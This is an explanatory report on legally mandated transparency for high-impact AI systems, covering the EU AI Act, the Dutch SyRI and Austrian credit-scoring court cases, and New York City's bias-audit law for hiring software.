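# Mandatory transparency for high-impact AI systems, and whether it can be enforced

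## What transparency rules ask for, and what makes them enforceable

Transparency rules for artificial intelligence legally require organisations that build or use certain AI systems to tell people when a system is in use, keep records of how they designed and tested it, explain individual decisions and report failures. The rules mostly target high-impact AI systems, whose decisions or capabilities can seriously affect people's rights, livelihood or safety. These include software that screens job applicants and the most capable general-purpose models, which can draft a contract or help someone attack a computer network.

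The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in listed uses such as hiring, policing and credit, or in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act imposes these duties because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. South Korea and several US states have passed their own laws.

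A loan-scoring system shows what such laws involve. A software company (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) trains a model on past loans and sells it to a bank (the deployer). The bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the system returns a score. The bank refuses applicants who score below a cut-off.

### Who needs to know what

A disclosure rule has to specify what developers and deployers should disclose and to whom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert working group's advice on regulating the most capable models, treats these as the two core issues. The appropriate disclosures differ a good deal between the loan system's four audiences.

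| Audience | What they need to know | Instrument | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | That software scored the application, and what counted against it | Notice; explanation | The applicant, but only for facts such as a wrong income figure |
| The bank | What the score means and for which borrowers it is unreliable | Instructions for use; audit report | The bank, by comparing scores with later repayments |
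| The regulator | How the developer built and tested the system, how it scored particular people, what went wrong | Technical documentation; logs; incident reports | The regulator's own specialists, if it has any |
| The public | That the system exists, what it is for, whether some groups fare worse | Public register; published audit report | Journalists and researchers who can gather enough cases |

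A notice is the least demanding of these instruments because it can be a single sentence. In the EU, notice and labelling duties for chatbots and AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duty to notify loan applicants is one of the high-risk duties, which EU legislators have postponed to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

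An explanation goes further, because it concerns one person's case. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the applicant will be able to ask the bank what role the system played and what the "main elements of the decision" were. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who do not know why an algorithm refused them cannot contest an unfair or mistaken refusal. The bank must give this explanation even though it did not build the model. It may know little more about the model than the developer has passed on, so much depends on the instructions for use. *Article 13*, as RGPD reprints it, requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If they are vague, the bank will struggle to explain the decision clearly.

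The most detailed requirements are those that serve the regulator. Technical documentation is the file a developer keeps on a system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits. It supports the conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. Developers often carry out this check themselves. Logs automatically record what the system did each time someone used it, so an inspector can look up a single refusal and see which inputs produced which score. Incident reports cover failures after release. For credit scoring, the European Commission adds an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, whose results go to the national authority.

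The public gets less information. Developers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them, but private banks don't have to register theirs. A journalist could learn from the database that the loan system is on the market, but not which banks use it.

An audit report can serve the public, the bank or the regulator, depending on who may read it. Its value also depends on the auditor's access and independence. *The California Report* calls for disclosure of how much time and access an outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid for the work, and whether the evaluator was free to publish the findings. Without those details, readers cannot tell how thorough the evaluation was.

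### Model cards and datasheets

Most of these documents had voluntary predecessors. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its developer and version, intended and unsuitable uses, underlying data, performance measures and ethical concerns. The most demanding part was a breakdown of test results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. They overlooked that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women were hired for neither job. A loan system could likewise approve women and older people at ordinary rates while refusing older women.

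Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the matching proposal for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, which uses suit it, and who maintains it.

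Both proposals let the writer decide what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a description of the training data might be impossible in practice, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Gebru and colleagues said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better.

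Voluntary disclosure has also been patchy. *The California Report* cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for risks, 32% for the sources of training data and 15% for the effects of models once in use. A statute can compel developers to disclose the missing information, but someone other than the developer has to be able to check whether it is true.

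### What a duty to disclose can and cannot reveal

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is deliberate secrecy, by a company protecting its product or a state protecting its methods. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the inherent complexity of learned models. Even a specialist with full access to a model may be unable to explain in understandable terms why it produced a given output.

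Deliberate secrecy is the kind that a legal duty can remove, at least for the regulator. A statute can compel the loan developer to hand over its test results, and confidentiality rules can keep those results from competitors. Legislators still tend to leave some protection. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, an authority may see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests based on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

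Law can partly overcome a lack of technical literacy. A statute can't teach loan applicants statistics, but it can require banks to write for lay readers, and a legislature can fund specialists at the regulator.

A duty to disclose can't make a complex system understandable. If the loan system adds up points for fifteen listed factors, the bank can show the applicant the sum. If it combines thousands of small decision rules, publishing them all would explain nothing to the applicant and perhaps little to the developer. A law can still require evidence about the system's behaviour, such as error rates by group or how the score changes when income rises and everything else stays the same. It can also forbid certain decisions from being made with a model that nobody can explain, though that restricts use and goes beyond transparency. Experiments can partly answer how much an inspector can learn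 from outputs alone, compared with access to a model's internals.

### How laws mark out high-impact AI

Lawmakers have mostly defined the systems they want to reach by use, by the computation that went into training, or by the developer's revenue.

The EU defines high-risk systems by their intended use, so its rules cover the loan system directly. Even a small, simple model counts if it is meant to judge creditworthiness, including when a credit agency runs it and passes the score to a lender. The difficulty is with systems at the edges of the list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude fraud detection, the valuation of collateral, loans for leisure or travel, and premium credit cards from the credit category. They also exclude a system that only sets prices, even if it uses a credit score, but cover a single system that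 both scores and prices. A developer could therefore sell the two functions separately and keep the pricing system outside the high-risk rules, even though a high enough interest rate can exclude a borrower as surely as a refusal. The draft requires developers who say their credit system serves only non-essential services to demonstrate this to the authority.

A list of uses works badly for general-purpose models because they have no fixed purpose, so legislators have turned to training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The Commission can lift the presumption for a particular model, or designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold for "frontier models" is 10^26 FLOP. Developers can estimate the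 figure before training starts, which gives them time to prepare. *The California Report* counts this among the measure's strengths.

Training computation has become a weaker measure as methods have changed. Developers now get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, but the thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) do not count that computation. The paper estimates that a capability which would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model. *The California Report* suggests that operators of computing facilities might verify the totals, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own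 figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The measure also misses the loan system, which needs a tiny fraction of the computation and may decide thousands of applications a week.

Revenue thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance. California's law defines a "large frontier developer" by annual revenue above $500 million. Most of its requirements apply only where the developer and the model both cross their thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and few models did when the law passed. Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *The California Report* warns that small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models, while a revenue test on its own could cover a large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI.

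Counting users would come closer to measuring impact. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, EU law lets it consider the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. But user counts exist only after release, too late for any duty about how developers choose training data.

### Five conditions of enforceability

A disclosure duty can apply to the right AI system and still have no effect. Whether it can be enforced depends on five conditions, and a legislature can meet some without meeting others.

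1. The duty must be precise enough to breach. If the law asks the bank for a "meaningful" explanation, the bank can send every refused applicant the same polite letter and argue that it complied. If the law asks for the four factors that lowered the score most, a letter without them is a breach. Incident reporting needs similar care. *The California Report* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried the important reports under trivial ones.

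2. Someone must be able to detect the breach. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that one was due. A false entry in the technical file may look exactly like a true one until an inspector runs the test again. Detection is harder still when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, since an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the rule. *The California Report* takes New York's experience as a warning of this.

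3. An authority must have the powers and the staff to act. For AI that banks use, the AI Act gives the job to the national financial supervisor, as the text in Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke (2024), *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, shows. That supervisor knows banks well and can demand their records. It may still have nobody who can test a machine-learning model, and then the documents will sit unread.

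4. The penalty must outweigh the gain from silence. What counts is the fine multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If hiding a flaw saves the bank €2 million and the supervisor catches one such case in twenty, a fine has to exceed €40 million before honesty is the cheaper course. Damage to the bank's reputation adds to the penalty, and better detection lowers the fine required.

5. Action must come early enough to matter. Legislators face a real difficulty here, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call an evidence dilemma: rules written too soon may entrench the wrong policy, and rules written too late leave people exposed in the meantime. The same clock runs for each decision. An applicant who needs a mortgage to buy a particular flat has perhaps a few weeks. A ruling two years later that the bank should have explained its refusal may help the next applicant,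 provided the bank has not replaced the system by then.

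## Courts and secret scoring: a Dutch welfare system and an Austrian credit refusal

Privacy and data protection law gave people some protection against secret scoring before the AI Act. In February 2020 The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), stopped a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, relying on the convention's right to private life. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on a credit agency that would not explain a woman's score. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

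### The Dutch fraud model

The Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, linked files from different public bodies to identify people worth investigating for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and other agencies could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it. SyRI got a legal basis in January 2014, but Dutch authorities had already been linking files for years. A project launched in 2005 used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

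The law let the minister use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, student finance, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, health insurance and whether someone had to follow a civic integration programme. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

In the first phase of each project, the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data for municipalities, combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the records against a risk model. The model gave points for every risk indicator a person matched, with more points for less probable indicators, and flagged anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off. The foundation then restored the identities of the people flagged. In the second phase, analysts at the social affairs inspectorate decided which of them to report as worth investigating.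 A risk report could stay on file for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

The state explained the points and the cut-off in court but refused to disclose the indicators, the model built from them or the data that any particular project had used, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The public had only a few examples from the legislative papers, such as a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell the people whose data it processed, or even those it reported. They could ask to consult the register of risk reports, but only someone who already suspected something would have reason to ask.

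The state had some reason to keep the indicators secret, because a fraudster who knew that the model counted garages could rent them in someone else's name. But showing the indicators to the judges in confidence would have carried far less of that risk, and the state gave the judges nothing they could verify. The two sides also disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants, a coalition of civil society groups joined by a trade union, described a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state described a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The court said it could not check the state's account. It assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

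### Why the court stopped it

The judges accepted most of the state's case for fighting fraud. Nobody disputed its figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the court agreed that the government should use new technology against it. But the court ruled against the law because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life, and found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

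People the model had flagged could hardly mount a defence without knowing what had counted against them, and those it had not flagged could not check whether the state had used their data lawfully. The court also worried about discrimination, because the state had run SyRI only in what it called problem districts and the model might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. Because the indicators were secret, nobody outside could tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The analysts' manual check did not reassure the judges, because how the analysts made their final selection was also secret. No independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined, and each agency assessed only its own files.

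The court found that nobody could rule out discrimination by SyRI, though it did not find that the system discriminated. It held this uncertainty against the state because the state had withheld the evidence. This is a powerful response to secrecy, since a party can lose solely because it discloses nothing.

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding but refused to order the state to disclose the risk models from two of the projects, so a family flagged in Rotterdam could not learn from the judgment why SyRI had flagged them. The court held that the law's unlawfulness did not in itself oblige the state to hand over the models, and it pointed the claimants to a separate procedure in the administrative courts. It also declined to order the destruction of the data. The state had to pay €3,250.51 in costs.

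The judgment came a little over 22 months after the claimants served their summons on 27 March 2018, and six years after the law took effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal the judgment.

### A register with no duty to register

The Dutch government launched the Algorithm Register, a public register of the algorithms Dutch authorities use, in 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first, and lists the system's category, status and type of impact assessment. A citizen can learn from the entry that the system exists and roughly what it does.

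The Algorithm Register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to about 1,000 that September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). By June 2026, the register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations.

Nobody has established how many impactful algorithms the government uses, so it is unclear how complete the register is. The campaign group Open State (2024) estimated that it covered 2% of them in December 2024. If that was about right, and the total has not changed, coverage in June 2026 would be around 4%. Agencies that have counted their own systems give firmer numbers, though these date from mid-2025. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the tax administration had 84 impactful algorithms and had dealt with 39 of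 them, which produced 35 entries. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) reported that the justice and asylum ministries had published three high-risk AI systems and had seven left to publish.

Coverage is just as uneven among municipalities. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht 45. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing anything, and Gouda and Roermond had not joined. A resident of Gouda can't tell whether the city uses no such systems or has not listed them.

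Authorities have no legal duty to register their systems. In its September 2025 letter, the interior ministry told parliament that it did not yet consider such a duty appropriate, though it had asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

The systems most like SyRI are among the later ones to be registered. Central government has promised to register its risk-selection tools by the end of 2026, according to a letter from the economic affairs ministry, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Agencies may still leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit, and the state defended SyRI's secrecy on the same grounds. Leaving these criteria off a public website may be reasonable, but it becomes a problem if no independent inspector can check the full list for bias.

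Public agencies still don't tell people that they have been selected. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) reports on a small survey in which agencies said their decisions do not mention that risk selection played a part, though some were working on it. The researchers also suspected that agencies do not always recognise their own tools as risk selection, and so would never enter those tools in the register. The government is waiting for a study of administrative law before it decides how to inform people individually.

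### Who has to explain a credit score

The GDPR gives individuals a more direct route. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, they can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

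Credit scoring used to fit these rules badly, because a credit agency calculates the score and a bank acts on it. The agency could say that it had made no decision, and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The law firm TLT notes that applicants would face a gap in protection if the agency fell outside Article 22.

The CJEU closed that gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The law firm Michalsons sets out the holding in full. The case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

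Whether Article 22 covers a credit agency depends largely on whether lenders rely "strongly" on its score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender treats the score as one consideration among many, the agency may again fall outside Article 22. Neither the agency nor an applicant can easily know how each lender uses the scores.

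Fraud selection can fall outside Article 22 for a similar reason. The Hague court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions in the GDPR's sense. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that software does not make such decisions if it only chooses files for an official to examine, any legal effects follow meaningful human involvement, and the selection has no other serious effect on the person. It added that people should be able to know about the selection when a decision follows. On that reading, a credit applicant can have a stronger right to an explanation than a benefit claimant whom software has selected for investigation, although the AI Act's right to an explanation may narrow the difference.

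### A ten-euro phone contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

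It had told her very little, explaining only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before October 2019 | The operator refuses CK a contract. The data protection authority orders an explanation, and the agency challenges the order. |
| 23 October 2019 | Austria's Federal Administrative Court finds that the agency breached the GDPR. The decision becomes final. |
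| Between then and February 2022 | Vienna's city council, the enforcing authority, refuses to enforce the decision. CK sues. |
| 11 February 2022 | The Vienna Administrative Court refers the case to the CJEU. |
| 8 December 2022 | The CJEU suspends the case until it has decided SCHUFA. |
| 14 February 2024 | The CJEU resumes the case. |
| 27 February 2025 | The CJEU gives judgment. |

CK had already won in October 2019, but the city council decided that the agency had done enough, even though it had given her no further information since losing. The CJEU's judgment came five years and four months after that win. The credit refusal was earlier still, though the judges did not date it. Fourteen months of the delay were spent waiting for the SCHUFA ruling. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

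### What counts as an explanation

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what CK needed, including the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her verify all this, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

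The CJEU instead read the GDPR as giving people a right to an explanation, and it based what the explanation must contain on the right's purpose, which is to let people contest the decision. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The company must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

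An invented case shows the difference. Suppose an agency scores people from 0 to 100 and a phone company refuses anyone below 50. This letter would fail:

> We calculated your creditworthiness automatically from socio-demographic data, to which our system gives equal weight. We cannot tell you more because our method is a trade secret.

The customer cannot tell which data the agency used or what to dispute. Suppose the agency then adds its formula:

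score = 100 / (1 + e^−(0.6 − 0.7u + 0.2y))

Here u is the number of unpaid bills on record and y the number of years at the current address. The formula is complete, and a statistician could work out everything from it. Most phone customers could not, and a real model would have many more terms. The following letter draws on the same formula and would probably satisfy the ruling:

> Our software gave you a score of 35 out of 100. The phone company refuses contracts below 50. We based the score only on the two unpaid bills in our records and the one year you have lived at your current address. The bills mattered most. With only one unpaid bill, your score would have been 52, enough for the contract. Three years at your address instead of one would have raised your score only to 45. If you tell us that either bill is not yours, an employee will review your case.

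The comparisons in the letter follow the CJEU's suggestion that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. They also help the customer see what to dispute. A person who has never missed a payment knows to challenge the unpaid bills, while one who does owe the money can see that moving house had little effect on the result.

The letter must be true. The information the agency gave CK pointed to good credit, but the operator refused her for bad credit. The CJEU held that the agency must explain any such difference. It did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores, and without similar data a customer has little means of checking whether the explanation matches the calculation. For complicated models, whether the two match is partly a technical question that researchers can test by experiment. A customer also can't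 tell from an individual letter how the software treats groups. If it marked down everyone in an immigrant neighbourhood, each resident would get a clear explanation mentioning an address, but none of them could see the pattern that worried the judges in The Hague.

### What happens to a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can plausibly meet all three conditions. Competitors could copy a good one, and applicants might learn to game it. Austrian law also generally denied people access to their own data wherever access would compromise a company's business secrets.

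The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and may order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the applicant with nothing.

Before the ruling, an Austrian agency could cite its trade secret and tell the applicant almost nothing. Now an agency that makes that claim must disclose its method to an official. The judges in The Hague had no such procedure when the state withheld SyRI's indicators from them. A company with a simple model will often find it easier to write a decent letter, since the letter above reveals far less than the formula would.

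The procedure works only if the authority or court can understand what it receives. The Vienna court needed an outside expert even for a credit score. Because the authority or court weighs each case separately, an agency can make the same secrecy claim against the next applicant.

### Enforcement by complaint

In both cases, courts acted against secrecy that other institutions had tolerated. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation, had warned in 2014 that SyRI's list of data seemed designed for the widest possible reach, but the system went ahead. The Austrian legislature had written the trade-secret exception into law. One person's dispute over €10 a month then led to an interpretation that binds courts in every EU country, so later applicants do not have to establish again that the right exists.

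Few people would have pursued the case as long as CK did, because the contract was worth €120 a year and a person who needs a phone will find another operator long before a court rules. CK knew she had something to complain about because the operator turned her down and gave a reason. But most people whose files went through SyRI never heard of it, so that case needed organisations able to sue on behalf of the public. The court ruled that the claims of the two individuals who had joined the organisations were inadmissible.

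The companies and agencies also lost little by delaying. Neither judgment imposed a fine. Dun & Bradstreet kept its method from CK for more than five years after losing in court, and the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment took the company's side. An agency that expects the same treatment has little reason to explain itself when first asked. A deadline for giving the disputed information to the authority, with a penalty for each day of delay, would give agencies more reason to comply than another favourable judgment would.

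Data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The GDPR already lets them demand all the information they need from a company, and binds their staff to professional secrecy. A credit agency probably sends much the same explanation to everyone who asks, so an authority could compare that explanation with the scoring model behind it and correct it for everyone at once.

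## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that rely on software to choose between job candidates to have an outside auditor calculate how each group fares, and to publish the figures. Individual explanations don't provide this comparison between groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) went through two rounds of rule-making and postponed enforcement twice before beginning it on 5 July 2023.

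### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Early screening counts, so the law can cover a program that ranks 500 applications when the recruiter reads only the top 50. According to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a program that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply does not count, because those people have not applied yet.

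The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the agency's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two companies rent the same ranking program. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and a written test 25%. The second gives the interview 40% and the ranking 35%. Only the first company needs an audit, and an applicant to both has no way of knowing that. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers it, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge that judgement.

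### What a covered employer has to do

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or list auditors. Employers are responsible for the audit, even though most rent their tools. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

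The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the share the tool selected, and the date the employer began using the tool. At least 10 business days in advance, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that a tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it looks at. For job applicants, a single standing notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability. The employer does not have to offer everyone a human review, so someone who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

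Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total penalty for a breach is uncertain. A single violation lasting a full year would carry a maximum penalty of $547,500.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer whose audit shows a wide gap between groups can publish the figures and keep using the tool, though it may be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

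### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) bases it on selection rates:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women to an interview. The selection rates are 40/100 = 0.40 for men and 24/80 = 0.30 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors repeat the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted this kind of breakdown in model cards.

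US regulators have a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination and deserves a closer look. The women's ratio in this example is just below 0.80. If the tool had advanced two more women, it would have been 0.81. With so few applicants, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six even if the tool treated both sexes alike. The city has set no standard of statistical significance for the audits.

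The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. Fewer of the women may have held a licence that the job requires, or the software may have lowered scores for career breaks. To find out, an auditor would need to know the applicants' qualifications and how the tool weighed them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how they gain access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

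Averages can hide discrimination altogether. The rules let an audit pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and those employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. In this invented example, the tool favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
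| Office jobs | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The published figure would be a perfect 1.00. This is a practical concern. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability. An audit limited to race and sex would not have revealed that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected older applicants. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over the software.

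### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates.

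| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The true numbers were probably somewhat higher, because the students didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers sent by email, and a follow-up survey found two reports they had missed. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs. But a report that a trained student can't find in half an hour is of little use to an ordinary applicant. The researchers also judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

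The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may not have given it enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, been unaware of the law, or had an audit they did not want to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no published audit and can't tell whether the law required one. They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

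Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but the researchers could not check, because they had no power to examine how those companies made their decisions.

Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.80. This doesn't prove that many unfavourable reports are missing, since the employers with the fairest tools may have been the most eager to publish.

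An employer can save money by not publishing its audit results. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 knows that publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue. If the employer thinks the city has a one in fifty chance of catching it, the expected fine for a year of not publishing is at most about $11,000 for a single violation, a small fraction of what iTutorGroup paid.

### How the city looked for violations

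A city agency has powers that students lack, so it might have been able to tell which employers were breaking the law by publishing nothing. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It received two in the whole period, according to *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), from the local news site Hoodline. One reason may be that complaints did not get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly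 breaking the law.

DCWP also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The agency had a written enforcement workbook for such checks and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither when deciding whether these companies had complied.

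How the agency picked the companies matters even more than how it checked them. Timko and Schmidt note that the agency took all 32 from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published an audit. The review therefore looked only at employers that had accepted that the law covered them, and could not have caught any that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

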